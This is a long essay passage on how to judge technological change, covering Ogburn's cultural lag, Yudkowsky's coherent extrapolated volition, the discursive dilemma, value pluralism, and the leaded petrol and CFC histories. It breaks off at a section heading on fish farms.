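Many complaints about technology are about coherence, meaning whether the parts of a society fit together, rather than about collapse. People say, for example, that the law hasn't caught up with self-driving cars, or that a society has acquired new weapons without the institutions to control them. A society's values can also fail this standard by conflicting with one another.

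### Ogburn's theory of cultural lag

In 1922 the American sociologist William F. Ogburn set out the best-known theory of the misfit between technology and institutions. He distinguished "material culture", meaning tools, machines, buildings and goods, from "adaptive culture", meaning the customs, laws and institutions through which people adjust to material conditions. In modern times material culture usually changes first, partly because each invention gives later inventors more to combine. Adaptive culture follows after a delay, which Ogburn called a cultural lag, and in the meantime people live under rules made for conditions that no longer exist. According to Otis Dudley Duncan's obituary essay *William Fielding Ogburn* (Society for the History of Technology), Ogburn traced most of what we call social problems to such delays.

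Ogburn gave several reasons for the delay. People attach stronger moral approval to customs and institutions than to machines. A new law may help only one class, yet the whole society has to pass it. Scheduling also slowed change, because most American state legislatures in his day met only every two years, often for short sessions.

His most detailed case was industrial accidents in the United States. When people worked with hand tools, accidents were few, and the common law of negligence dealt with them tolerably well by letting an injured person sue whoever was at fault. Factories and railways then made accidents common, and in the same period judges developed three defences for employers. An employer could argue that the worker had accepted the ordinary risks of the job, that the worker had been partly careless, or that a fellow worker had caused the accident. An English court accepted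 the fellow-worker defence in 1837, and an American court in 1841. Some states later weakened these defences, but when New York's labour department investigated 902 accidents, it found that 44% of the injured had received nothing, not even their medical expenses.

Workers' compensation laws replaced the lawsuit with a nearly automatic payment that depended on the injury. Germany had such a law by 1884. No American state had one in force before 1910, but by January 1922, 42 of the 48 did. Ogburn put the end of the lag at about 1915, when most of the industrial states had changed their laws.

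To date the start of the lag, Ogburn had to estimate the number of accidents, because nobody had counted them. In 1870 about 3.5 million American men worked in manufacturing, mining, transport and trade. If work accidents killed them at the rate of the 1910s, about one in a thousand each year, roughly 3,500 died in 1870 and about 300,000 over the next forty years. Ogburn concluded that the country had needed compensation laws since between 1850 and 1870, which made the lag about half a century.

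### Where the value judgement enters

Ogburn could date the end of the lag from the statutes, but no record showed when it began. He was looking for the date when accidents had become so numerous that states *should* have passed compensation laws, and that depends on who ought to bear the cost of an injury. Ogburn thought it unjust to leave all of it with the worker. Someone who believed that wages already paid workers for the risks they took could accept all his figures and find no lag, while someone who thought employers had owed compensation from the first factory accident would date the beginning of the lag decades earlier.

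This judgement is easy to miss because the result is expressed in years. Ogburn did not intend to moralise, and preferred the term "social change" to "progress" because he wanted one free of moral implications (quoted in Godin, 2010, *Innovation Without the Word*). Mills (2000), in *The Sociological Imagination*, first published in 1959, objected that talk of cultural lag contains judgements "disguised as statements about a time sequence". The disguise may have been part of the theory's appeal. According to *Theoretical inertia in American sociology*, a study of why the theory stayed popular from the 1920s to the 1950s, it let social scientists take sides on social issues while appearing impartial.

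One of Ogburn's shorter examples has the same problem. The Hopi of Arizona lived on top of steep mesas, probably for defence, and most of them were still there fifty years after the danger of attack had passed. Ogburn thought moving down sooner would have saved them much labour, since women had to carry water up several hundred feet every day. He didn't ask whether they had other reasons to stay in their old villages. If they did, they chose to stay, and only an outsider who considered nothing but labour would call the delay a lag.

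The word "lag" also implies that the slower part ought to catch up, but Briggle and Mitcham point out in *Cultural Lag* that this doesn't follow. When a technology and a law no longer fit, people can change the law, slow the technology down or redesign it, and they argue that the choice depends on what kind of life people think is good. Ogburn did not always think society should adapt to technology. Godin reports that in 1933 a presidential committee whose research Ogburn directed recommended both speeding up the changes that lagged and slowing down those that came too fast. Mills added that technology itself can lag, and gave household equipment and personal transport as examples from his own time.

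Mills also complained that people who talk of lag rarely ask whose interests lie behind it. The accident case supports him. The employers' defences were new and arrived early in the railway age, so the law adapted to industry quite quickly, but in the employers' favour. "Lag" is a poor name for that. Ogburn partly saw this. He remarked that the delay would probably have been shorter if society had consisted only of workers liable to injury, and he knew that ignorance was no excuse once Germany had shown how to fix the problem.

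### Must the parts of a culture fit?

Osborne's thesis, *Cultural Lag Does Not Exist*, criticizes cultural lag theory for presuming that cultures are integrated and that change should run in a progressive direction. If a culture were like a clock, changing the size of one wheel would make the others defective. Ruggiero, in *Culture, Change, and Cultural Lag*, still describes culture somewhat like this, writing that its elements "fit together in a meaningful way", so that a change in one usually brings changes in others.

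Ogburn was more cautious than some of his followers. He cited anthropological evidence that men in hunting societies might have one wife or several, and that women's standing could be high or low among both hunters and farmers. He concluded that societies can exist with very different combinations of parts. He wrote that a country can survive without unemployment insurance but may be much better off with it.

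That concession answers part of Osborne's charge, but it weakens the theory considerably. If a society can live with the misfit, the complaint must be that people would live better without it, and that complaint rests on an outcome standard. Someone who wants to know whether American accident law failed could ask directly how many injured workers fell into poverty.

Osborne also argues that nobody could prove the theory wrong. Even Brinkman and Brinkman, who defend it, quote the complaint that a theory containing lags can fit "virtually any configuration". A defender can say the lag was short if the law changes soon after the technology, or that it is still going on if the law never changes. Sometimes culture changes first. Ogburn himself cited early Buddhist India as a place where religion drove other changes, and values may also shift without new technology, as in the "cultural drift" that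 worries the economist Robin Hanson. Ogburn also admitted that an old arrangement will appear to lag as soon as somebody thinks of a better one.

I think a narrower version survives, and another of Ogburn's examples shows what it looks like.

 

American states raised most of their revenue from a general property tax, which its defenders considered fair because it taxed all property. It roughly did so when most wealth was land, buildings and livestock, which assessors could see, but stocks and bonds were easy to hide. In Cincinnati, the assessed value of real estate rose from $66 million to $144 million between 1866 and 1892, while that of personal property, which included stocks and bonds, fell from $67 million to $45 million, even though industry and finance were growing fast. By 1911, personal property provided only 5% of New York's state tax revenue.

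We can call this a misfit without a theory of just taxation, because the tax had stopped doing what its own supporters said made it fair. The claim concerns only one law and one change in the economy, and anyone can check it against the assessments. It leaves open whether the state should reform the tax or abolish it.

Even a real misfit may be good, since a rule can have a bad purpose. The cotton gin, which made short-fibred cotton profitable, fitted well with the laws and dominant opinions of the slaveholding American South. Abolitionists improved that society by making it less coherent.

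### When wishes agree and when they don't

Values can also fail to fit one another. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) tried to turn agreement among people's values into a guide for action. Because people's present wishes are often ill-informed, he proposed that a very powerful AI should aim at what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. Working this out is what he meant by extrapolating their volition, or will.

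In the later version described in Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, "coherent" means that the AI acts only to the extent that most existing people, once extrapolated, would want the same things. Nearly everyone might want not to be turned into paperclips, for example, but disagree about much else. Yudkowsky does not assume that people's wishes will agree. In a remark quoted in Alignment Forum's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, he says the AI should act only on the coherent parts. Where people's wishes could settle on several different outcomes, it should keep acceptable options open and leave the choice to them.

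So Ogburn treats a misfit as a fault to repair, whereas Yudkowsky treats disagreement as a limit on what anyone may do on everyone's behalf. If very little passed the filter, the AI would have little to do. LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* lists among the proposal's main problems that human values may not converge. It also reports that Yudkowsky considered the essay obsolete almost immediately, because he had confused a way of starting the process with a description of a nice place to live.

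Keeping options open is not always neutral, because some choices can't be left open for everyone at once. Suppose that, after full reflection, half of humanity would want nobody to alter children's genes and the other half would want parents to decide. An AI that left the matter to parents would give the second half exactly what it wanted.

### How consistent people make an inconsistent society

It can be hard even to tell what a group agrees on, because people who each reason consistently can produce an inconsistent set of collective judgements. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit studied this problem, known as the discursive dilemma. Legal scholars had already noticed a version of it in courts with several judges.

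Suppose three equally large groups have to decide whether to permit a new technology. All agree that they should permit it if and only if it is safe and its gains are fairly shared.

| | Is it safe? | Are its gains fairly shared? | Should it go ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Trade unionists | Yes | No | No |
| Residents | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

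Each group in the table reasons consistently. Two of the three think the technology is safe, two think its gains are fairly shared, and two want to stop it. If the groups adopt the majority view on each question, they conclude that the technology meets both conditions for approval but shouldn't be approved.

This happens because the two majorities consist of different people. Engineers and unionists form the majority on safety, engineers and residents form the majority on fairness, and only the engineers belong to both. If more than three-quarters of people accept each of the two conditions, more than half must accept both, so the problem disappears. The required support rises with the number of conditions. With ten, more than 95% of people must accept each one to guarantee a majority for the conclusion.

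The society can avoid contradicting itself by voting on only part of the question. If it votes on the two conditions and draws the conclusion from them, it approves a technology that two-thirds of its people want to stop. This also gives the unionists a reason to lie, since they can block a technology they consider unfair by voting "unsafe". If the society votes only on the final question, it rejects the technology but can't give a reason that a majority accepts. The developer can't learn what to fix, since most people think the technology is safe and most think it is fair.

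In 2002 List and Pettit proved that this problem is general. When questions are linked as they are here, no voting rule can guarantee complete and consistent collective judgements if it accepts any consistent set of individual judgements, gives everyone's judgement equal weight and treats every question in the same way. A society therefore has to relax at least one of these requirements, and in practice it usually gives up the equal treatment of questions by letting some votes settle others.

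A judge of technological change should therefore hesitate to call a society confused or hypocritical because its decisions conflict. A country might accept one year that a technology is safe, accept the next year that its benefits are fairly spread, and then ban it, even though no citizen has changed their mind. Teaching people to reason better would not help, because their reasoning was sound. Yudkowsky's filter could produce the same kind of conflict if it accepted whatever most people wanted on each question separately, which is a reason to require something much closer to unanimity.

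### The case against needing agreement

The British philosopher Stuart Hampshire thought it was a mistake to want harmony of values. In *Justice Is Conflict*, published at the end of the 1990s, he rejected Plato's view that the parts of a just city, or a just soul, are in harmony. He did not expect reasoning to reconcile people's ideas of a good life, which come from different histories, temperaments and attachments. Like Isaiah Berlin, he thought good aims could conflict without anyone being in error. He also did not think a person would be better off without inner conflict.

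Hampshire thought that people can share a way of conducting their conflicts. Courts, parliaments and councils differ greatly, but a fair one hears the other side before it decides. The losing side may still think the decision wrong, but it has been heard and can try again. Hampshire thought the principle of hearing the other side was binding on everyone, because people already follow it when they privately weigh the reasons for and against an action. He believed they had learned this habit from public argument.

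In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025), Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues draw on Hampshire and take the argument further. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, and they argue against attempts, including Yudkowsky's, to align AI with a single set of human values. They challenge the assumption, which they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence, that rational people with enough time and information would eventually agree on one ethics. They compare it to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines. Mathematicians built consistent geometries without that axiom, and they propose to build an account of social life that doesn't assume convergence.

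They have several reasons for doing so. Deep disagreements seem to persist even when people have more education, information and time to think. Some people think a fair share is an equal one, while others think it should match need, effort or rank, and whole economies rest on each of these ideas. People are also bad at telling which of their own society's rules are vital to cooperation and which are arbitrary, because others punish them for breaking either kind. Anyone who tries to put a single vision of the good into effect is likely to end up coercing those who don't fit it.

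Yet societies with deep disagreements do last. Leibo and colleagues borrow an image from the philosopher Richard Rorty, who compared moral progress to sewing a large, many-coloured quilt. Each patch is a community with its own norms, and the stitches are traffic laws, property rights, courts, legislatures and habits of compromise. People may follow a rule they don't like because they think the process behind it is valid, because the state will make them, because the system suits them, or out of habit. Such a society is in danger when these ways of handling conflict break down, or when one community becomes powerful enough to dominate the rest. Leibo and colleagues therefore want many centres of authority, and AI systems that different communities can adapt to their own norms.

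They deny that this is relativism. Norms vary between communities, but the arrangements that let people live together can work well or badly anywhere, and people can study which kinds last. They also accept that better information can resolve some disagreements, and that peaceful coexistence often relies on widely held norms, such as the condemnation of war crimes. They regard those norms as practical achievements rather than timeless truths.

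This is a more convincing account of why societies hold together than the idea that they depend on shared ultimate values. It is less successful against Yudkowsky, whose proposal acts only where people's wishes converge, so it doesn't need them to converge everywhere. The remaining disagreement is about whether the wishes people would have under ideal conditions should outrank the ones they have now. Persistent disagreement in real societies can't show what people would think under ideal conditions, although it is the only kind of disagreement that someone judging those societies can observe.

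Counting force and habit among the stitches raises a more serious difficulty. A dictatorship can hold a very varied population together by force for decades. Leibo and colleagues give a good example of force, the American federal government's enforcement of school desegregation, but it is good because the cause was just. An explanation of how societies last shows only that they persist. Hampshire's principle also requires that people get a hearing, which the dictator's subjects never do.

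### What a verdict of failure can demand

A society has coherence of ends if its members share basic aims, or at least agree on how to rank them. It has coherence of procedures if its ways of settling disputes work together. In such a society, people know where to take a dispute, each side gets a hearing, the decision comes in time to matter, and other institutions either respect it or have a recognised way of overturning it.

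We can fairly call technological change a failure when a society's procedures don't fit together, but usually not just because its people have different goals. Almost any free society would fail a test that required shared goals, and a government could improve its score by silencing people who disagreed. Apparent agreement may also depend on who is counted, as in the slaveholding South, whose values look harmonious only if the enslaved are left out.

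Ogburn's accident case is stronger when judged this way. Employers and workers disagreed about who should pay for injuries before the compensation laws, and many no doubt still did afterwards. But the old system handled their dispute badly. In Illinois, only 53% of the injured workers who received compensation got it within two years. Legal expenses took between a tenth and a half of what courts awarded. Even someone who thought employers owed very little could call that a failure, without having to decide when the law should have changed.

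A clash between institutions is not enough for such a verdict. New York passed a general workers' compensation law in 1910, and the state's highest court struck it down the following year. Voters amended the state constitution in 1913, and the legislature passed a new law. The delay harmed injured workers, but each side had a recognised way to respond, and the dispute ended in a rule that both could use.

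The same test applies to the engineers, unionists and residents. Nobody can reasonably require them to agree about safety or fairness, but they can require their government to announce beforehand whether it will count votes on the conditions or on the final question, and to keep to that method even if the result is unwelcome. Otherwise, officials could choose the method after seeing the votes and get whichever answer they like.

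Coherence of procedures is still a value, and some people reject it. Someone who believes that a priesthood or a party already knows the right answer will see no point in hearing the other side. Coherence of procedures is also only a minimum standard, because a society can give everyone a hearing and still choose badly. But it shows how technology can wrong its opponents, by denying them a hearing, even when most people like the results. This happens if a technology spreads everywhere and becomes very hard to withdraw between two sessions of a legislature that meets every second year.

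## Testing for wisdom: whether judgement kept up with power

A society can hear every side, decide in time and still do something ruinous. People who then say it had more power than sense are judging its wisdom.

### From Daedalus to "technological adolescence"

The complaint took its modern form just after the First World War. In *Daedalus; or, Science and the future* (1923), the biologist J. B. S. Haldane predicted babies grown outside the womb and laboratory-made algae that would double wheat yields. He then raised an objection to his own optimism, that man armed with science is like "a baby with a box of matches". He answered that growing power forces people to improve. He argued that idealists had condemned war for centuries without effect, but once chemists had made it unbearable, governments set up the League of Nations. Haldane admitted that convincing most people might take "another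 world-war or two", and that such a war might delay world government by a couple of thousand years, which he thought a geologist would consider negligible.

The philosopher Bertrand Russell (1924), in *Icarus or The Future of Science*, replied that science only helps powerful people do what they already want. He compared people to dogs, which overeat when food is plentiful because they inherited the fierce appetite that wolves need when food is scarce. People have likewise kept their instinct for rivalry while acquiring far better weapons. Russell did not expect science to make people kinder, either. He thought physiologists might one day find an injection that made rulers benevolent, but would use it for that purpose only if they were already benevolent themselves.

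Haldane's answer works only for harms that people survive and can trace to a cause. Nobody would be left to learn from a war that killed everyone, and a slow poison may do damage for decades before anyone notices.

In *The Quest for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (1979), the astronomer Carl Sagan wrote that humanity was passing through a "technological adolescence", a phrase that many writers now use. A single radio message from another civilisation would show that a civilisation can survive this period, because the senders would have done so. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, took the phrase from the film of Sagan's novel *Contact* for his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. Kahn (2026) quotes Amodei's warning that it is "deeply unclear" whether our social and political systems are mature enough for the power that AI will bring.

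The word "adolescence" makes it sound more likely that a technological society will mature than the evidence allows. Most teenagers become adults because their bodies follow a course that billions of others have followed before, but nobody has watched a technological society grow up. The comparison with people would also imply that societies grow old and die.

### The argument and the missing yardstick

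Stated as an argument, the claim runs as follows:

1. New technology increases the harm that people can do, as well as the good.
2. The more harm a decision can do, the better people's judgement must be to keep them safe.
3. Power has grown faster than judgement.
4. The danger from bad decisions is therefore rising.

Russell drew a stronger conclusion in *The Impact of Science on Society* (1952), writing that unless wisdom grows as much as knowledge, "increase of knowledge will be increase of sorrow". His conclusion doesn't follow, because the benefits of knowledge may grow faster than the harms. Child mortality fell enormously in the same century that people invented nuclear weapons.

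The second premise has exceptions, because some inventions reduce the judgement people need. An electrical fuse, for example, protects a household whose members know nothing about wiring.

The third premise is the hardest to test. We can measure some kinds of power, such as the explosive yield of a bomb. When the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in 1954, Nielsen reports, the designers expected 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would stay inert. But wisdom has no unit, so we can't calculate the gap between it and power. At most, a judge can ask whether people's judgement was good enough for the decisions they faced.

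That standard can rise faster than people's judgement improves, so people can be wiser than their grandparents and still be in more danger. Suppose a government gets one major decision in ten wrong, and a new technology then makes each mistake ten times as harmful. To keep the expected harm the same, the government must get only one decision in a hundred wrong. If it improves to one in fifty, it makes a fifth as many mistakes as before, but the expected harm still doubles.

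Haldane noticed that new powers also change which actions are wise. Resignation in an epidemic was a religious virtue until people learned about hygiene, after which it became negligence. A society can become unwise without changing its habits, because it can now do more.

### What wisdom might be

In *Knowledge and Wisdom*, Russell wrote that most people think wisdom has failed to keep pace with knowledge, but disagree about how to define wisdom. Among the things that contribute to it, he put a sense of proportion first, meaning the ability to consider every important factor in a problem and give each its due weight. He thought specialisation had made this harder.

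Aristotle distinguished *techne*, the skill of making things by set procedures, from *phronesis*, or practical wisdom, knowing the right thing to do in a particular situation. Unpopular Front, a newsletter that applies the distinction to modern technology, notes that Aristotle thought the young could excel at geometry but could not have practical wisdom, which takes long experience of particular cases. This makes new technology especially difficult to judge wisely, since nobody has long experience of it. People can at best learn from similar cases, as doctors in the 1920s could learn about leaded petrol from lead paint.

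The philosopher Shannon Vallor starts from this difficulty in *Technology and the Virtues* (2016). She argues that because people can't foresee where technologies will lead, they need good character more than fixed rules. She lists twelve "technomoral" virtues, including honesty, self-control, humility, courage and care. The twelfth, technomoral wisdom, unites the others.

In 2020 the psychologist Igor Grossmann and his colleagues proposed a "common model" of what researchers in their field mean by wisdom. In this model, wise people recognise the limits of their knowledge, consider several points of view and adapt to the circumstances. They also have moral aims, such as balancing their own interests against other people's. Their thinking is easier to test than their aims, because a psychologist can score how someone reasons about a dispute without deciding who ought to win it. In an earlier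 experiment, Grossmann and Ethan Kross found that people reasoned more wisely about a friend's unfaithful partner than about their own, which is a good reason not to let a manufacturer be the only judge of its product.

### Wise people in unwise societies

These definitions are hard to apply to a society, because it has no single mind to weigh one thing against another. Its wisest members may have no power, and those in power may ignore what they privately believe. Needleman and Gee give an example in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* (2013). Emery Hayhurst, an Ohio health official and a paid consultant to the company that made the additive, declared leaded petrol safe at a government conference in 1925. A week earlier he had written privately that he could "quite agree" with a colleague who wanted to stop the public from using it, but he feared that progress could not continue under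 such restrictions "if we are to survive among the nations".

More wisdom might have made little difference in Hayhurst's case, because he already had the right worry. He lacked a position in which he could act on it without harm to himself or, as he saw it, to his country.

Russell also pointed out in *Icarus* that reformers imagine people like themselves will run their reforms, but "a reform, once achieved, is handed over to the average citizen". A society that behaves wisely only when exceptional people are in charge will not do so for long. A more useful test is whether its institutions find people with good judgement, give them some influence and still work tolerably well when ordinary people run them.

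### Two mistakes in judging

Outcome bias is the tendency to call a choice unwise because it turned out badly. In 1988 the psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey asked students to rate a doctor's decision to operate on a man with a heart condition. The known risk was the same in every version, but students rated the decision lower when the patient died.

Hindsight bias is a mistake about what people could have foreseen. In 1975 Baruch Fischhoff gave volunteers an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas, and told some of them how it had ended. Those volunteers thought that ending had been more likely than the others did, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know it.

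The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, a collection of case studies published in 2001, helps to guard against both errors. It separates harms that nobody could have foreseen from those where authorities ignored early warnings, or even "loud and late" ones. But the collection is biased, because it consists largely of warnings that proved right. A regulator who had obeyed every warning would have banned some harmless things too. In a chapter of the agency's second volume, from 2013, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 supposed false alarms and found only four in which regulators had clearly acted against a danger that wasn't there. Their result suggests that such mistakes are less common than critics of regulation claim, though it doesn't measure how often an early warning proves right.

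The other mistake is to call a society unwise because it wants something the judge doesn't. Russell invited this in *The Scientific Outlook* (1931) when he defined wisdom as "a right conception of the ends of life". Anyone who uses that definition will find wisdom mainly in people who share their aims. In *Icarus*, Russell expected governments to sterilise people to reduce what he called imbecility. He considered that reduction "a most desirable object", though he also predicted that governments would go on to sterilise rebels. Few readers today would judge anyone's wisdom by whether they shared that aim.

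A judge can avoid much of this by examining how a society made its choice:

- **Knowledge:** What did the people deciding know about the dangers and the alternatives, and what could they easily have found out?
- **Hearing:** Did they listen to people who had reason to object, and to experts with nothing to gain?
- **Response:** Did anyone act on the warnings, at least by investigating further?
- **Reversibility:** Could people undo the choice, and its effects, if it went wrong?

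Because luck also affects outcomes, a society can pass all four tests and still fare badly, or fail them all and avoid harm. The tests rest on the value judgements that it matters whether people get a hearing and whether their descendants can change course, but people with very different ideas of a good life can accept them.

### Leaded petrol

The two best-known cases come from the same inventor, the General Motors chemist Thomas Midgley. He proposed adding lead to petrol and later invented chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which turned out to destroy the ozone layer.

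| | Leaded petrol | CFCs |
|---|---|---|
| On sale | 1923 | Early 1930s |
| First warning of the danger to the public | 1922 | 1974 |
| First major national controls | 1970s | 1978 |
| International treaty | 1998 (Europe) | 1987 |
| Worldwide end of main use or production | 2021 | 2010 |
| Years from first warning to worldwide end | 99 | 36 |

In 1922, before leaded petrol went on sale, the chemist Mansfield Clark warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably hang low over busy streets. When the Surgeon General asked about the danger, Midgley replied that General Motors had considered it seriously, "although no actual experimental data has been taken". The company thus knew that it was selling a compound of a notorious poison and had not tested its effects in city streets.

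It also knew of an alternative to lead. In October 1921, Midgley drove to an engineers' meeting in a car running on petrol mixed with 30% alcohol, and he praised the fuel for burning cleanly and without knocking. By April 1925, he and his superior Charles Kettering were telling the public that only the lead additive would do. Cost was a serious drawback of alcohol, though, as Midgley had estimated that making it from farm waste would cost two dollars a gallon.

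In the autumn of 1924 five workers at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey died from the lead additive within days of one another, and the following May the Surgeon General called a conference, where the critics got a hearing. The Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public noticed. But the conference lasted less than seven hours, and the expected discussion of alternatives never took place.

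The makers suspended sales while a committee of experts studied 252 garage attendants, drivers and factory workers. After seven months, the committee found "no good grounds" for a ban. It added that longer exposure might still reveal harm and that the investigation "must not be allowed to lapse".

It did lapse. According to Needleman and Gee, the additive's manufacturer and General Motors conducted and paid for all research on it over the next forty years. Robert Kehoe, the industry's leading expert, found lead in workers who did not handle the additive and concluded that some lead in the body was natural and harmless. But those workers were in the same plant and breathed the same air as the workers who did handle it. *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe* (Needleman, 1998) presents Patterson, a geochemist, as Kehoe's great opponent. From the 1960s, independent scientists showed that people carried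 hundreds of times as much lead as their ancestors had before the industrial revolution.

Kovarik (2005), in *Ethyl*, blames the industry for ignoring the early warnings and financing scientists who were willing to support it. That is fair, but the government had a duty to investigate regardless of what the industry did. Its decision in 1926 to allow sales was defensible as a provisional one, because the evidence of harm to the general public was thin. The government had no such excuse over the next forty years, because its own experts had told it what to do next. In 1936 the Federal Trade Commission even ordered the additive's competitors to stop criticising it.

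The eventual ban on leaded petrol isn't strong evidence of wisdom either. Lead ruins the platinum in catalytic converters, so American carmakers needed unleaded petrol to meet new pollution rules. The Oxford Lead Symposium explains that regulators added limits on health grounds partly because they feared someone would invent a converter without platinum.

Cutting the lead in petrol quickly reduced the lead in people's blood. In American surveys from 1976 onwards, the two fell closely in line, according to *Lead in petrol* (1990). But lead is still in the soil, and most of the damage it does to a child's brain is permanent.

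### The ozone layer

CFCs deserve a different verdict, at least for their first forty years. Unlike several of the refrigerants they replaced, they did not burn or poison people, and nobody had any reason to think they would harm the upper atmosphere. Annual releases of the two most common CFCs exceeded 700,000 tonnes by the early 1970s, according to NOAA's *Defining the Threat to the Ozone Layer*. The damage was serious, but it came from ignorance that reasonable caution would not have corrected.

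That excuse no longer held after 1974, when the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy ozone. The University of Leicester's *Ozone and CFC's* lists what followed. The United States banned CFCs as aerosol propellants in 1978, and the European Community adopted voluntary limits a year later. Twenty nations signed a framework convention in March 1985, the year in which Joe Farman and his colleagues reported severe ozone loss over Antarctica. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required countries to cut production.

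Writers disagree about whether thirteen years was fast. *The Precautionary Principle and the Environment* (2021) describes an "immediate global response", and IGSD's *How Montreal Protocol Applied Precautionary Principle* (2021) calls the result "spectacular". Mégie (2006) argues that quicker action would have prevented the problem or eased it sooner, at modest extra cost. Ten years after his television series *Cosmos*, Sagan said in a commentary reproduced in *Our Technological Adolescence* that the steps on ozone and global warming were "too small and too slow". These writers broadly agree about the dates but use different baselines. The response was very fast compared with the response to leaded petrol, but slow compared with what governments could have done in 1975.

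An outcome alone, good or bad, doesn't show whether people judged wisely. Farman, in *Halocarbons and Stratospheric Ozone* (1990), thought that the world had probably escaped "by good fortune rather than good judgement". The chemist Paul Crutzen gave an example of that luck in his 1995 Nobel lecture. Bromine destroys ozone far more effectively than chlorine. If manufacturers had based their products on bromine instead, he said, there would have been an ozone hole everywhere, in every season, by the 1970s, perhaps before scientists understood the danger.

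The treaty shows good judgement about uncertainty. NIWA (2025) attributes the treaty's success partly to a grace period for poorer countries and to limits that governments could tighten step by step as the science changed. Negotiators did not have to know in 1987 how deep the cuts would need to be. Less than two years later, ministers meeting in Brussels accepted that production of the listed chemicals had to stop completely.

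They also overcame a bias that the European Environment Agency finds across its cases. The burdens of prevention are usually immediate and fall on identifiable people, while the harm from doing nothing comes later and falls on people who are harder to identify. CFC makers knew what a ban would cost them, but nobody could name the people who would otherwise get skin cancer in 2050.

Some CFCs last for more than a century, so undoing their effects will take much longer than undoing the decision to use them. A United Nations-backed assessment in 2022 projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

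### The long reflection

A society can correct its mistakes about petrol or refrigerants, even if late, but some future choices may allow no correction, such as redesigning human nature or fixing a single set of values for good. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that humanity first make itself safe from existential catastrophe, then take as long as it needs to work out what kind of future would be best, and only then do things it can't undo. He and MacAskill call the middle stage the "long reflection".

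In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill describes the long reflection as a stable world, safe from calamity, in which people debate the nature of the good life. He now treats it as one possible form of viatopia. His main reason for delaying commitment to one vision of society is the familiar argument against lock-in, that every generation's idea of the perfect society has looked obviously wrong to its descendants.

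But someone has to stop the people who won't wait. If one group settles other planets or redesigns its children while everyone else deliberates, it may decide the question for everyone. Robin Hanson argued in 2021 that only something like a world government could prevent this, and that a world used to such control might never give it up. Russell had faced a similar problem in *Icarus*. He thought a world government was necessary, but that people would create it only by force and it would be cruel at first. He hoped it would grow milder after putting down "the first half-dozen revolts", but he ended by wondering whether the collapse of civilisation might be preferable.

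Defenders reply that the restraint can be narrow. Ord would let ordinary life, politics and science continue. He asks only that people be confident enough about the general direction before each irreversible step, not that they finish reflecting before they act. MacAskill wrote in 2022 that the full version was unlikely and was better seen as an ideal to approximate. The Montreal Protocol shows that countries can give up a dangerous product without a world government. However, only a few companies made CFCs, substitutes were available, and a single cheating country could not have ruined the ozone layer. Where one defector can decide for everybody, this reply is much weaker and Hanson's objection stands.

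Waiting also has drawbacks. Bostrom calculated in 2003 that every second of delay in settling space forgoes an astronomical number of possible lives. But he concluded that a utilitarian should care much more about safety than speed. The resources in space will last for billions of years, so even a delay of ten million years would lose less than 1% of their value. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth more than that.

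Bostrom's calculation is little comfort to people alive today, who would die before a long delay ended. Its defenders can answer that medicine need not wait, because a cure for malaria closes off no future options. This answer fails when the benefit and the irreversible change come from the same invention. A treatment that greatly extended life would save millions of people, but it might also prolong a dictator's rule, as Caplan feared.

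The world must also survive the wait, and even a small yearly risk of catastrophe adds up over many years. Ord puts safety first for this reason. But if Bostrom is right about what safety requires, the problem of enforcement arises before the reflection begins.

A pause also doesn't guarantee that anyone will use it to think. In 1925 the makers of leaded petrol stopped selling it so that experts could study the danger. The experts worked in a hurry, and after sales resumed, only those selling petrol funded research.

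## Testing for steering: whether anyone chose the direction

The makers of leaded petrol decided to sell it, so we can ask whether their decision was wise. Dallas is harder to judge, because probably no one set out to build a city where a worker who gives up a car loses quick access to more than 99% of the jobs. Road engineers, carmakers, house builders and families produced it through thousands of smaller decisions, most of them sensible enough.

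Cases like this need the standard of steering. Power is unsteered when competition or some other process that nobody directs has large effects on how people live.

### "What governs?"

In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the political theorist Langdon Winner examines the fear that technology has escaped human control. In a passage quoted in the blog post *Reframing Technocracy*, he asks what governs, where political scientists usually ask who governs. He wants to know whether an advanced technological society has requirements that its leaders must meet, whoever they are.

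Any party that wins an election in a country with an electricity grid has to keep the grid running, which means finding fuel, training engineers and guarding power lines. In Winner's words, quoted in The Society Pages, a technology needs "the entire set of means to the means". People usually commit to such systems gradually, without noticing how hard it will be to withdraw, while side effects spread in ways nobody predicted. Winner called this "technological drift".

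He also wrote about "reverse adaptation", which Mars Hill Audio explains as people adjusting their ends to suit the technical means they have. For example, a council might want residents to reach work and shops easily, and buy equipment that counts passing cars. After some years, councillors may judge every street by how many cars get through it, and see a street where people can walk to everything as a failure. Reverse adaptation makes steering hard to test, because people may sincerely approve of a result they would have rejected beforehand.

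Most scholars of technology would object to calling it autonomous. Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* points out that specialists now describe society as shaping technology, while almost every prominent American who talks about AI describes it as out of control. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, borrows an image from Alex Roland's work on military technology, in which an invention opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it.

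A general may be free to ignore the machine gun and still lose to an opponent who uses it. The political scientist Allan Dafoe argued in 2015 that military and economic competition can constrain what happens on a large scale, even though each country or company can act uncompetitively for a while. If he is right, a society's members can lose control of its direction without machines having a will of their own.

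### A lake full of fish farms

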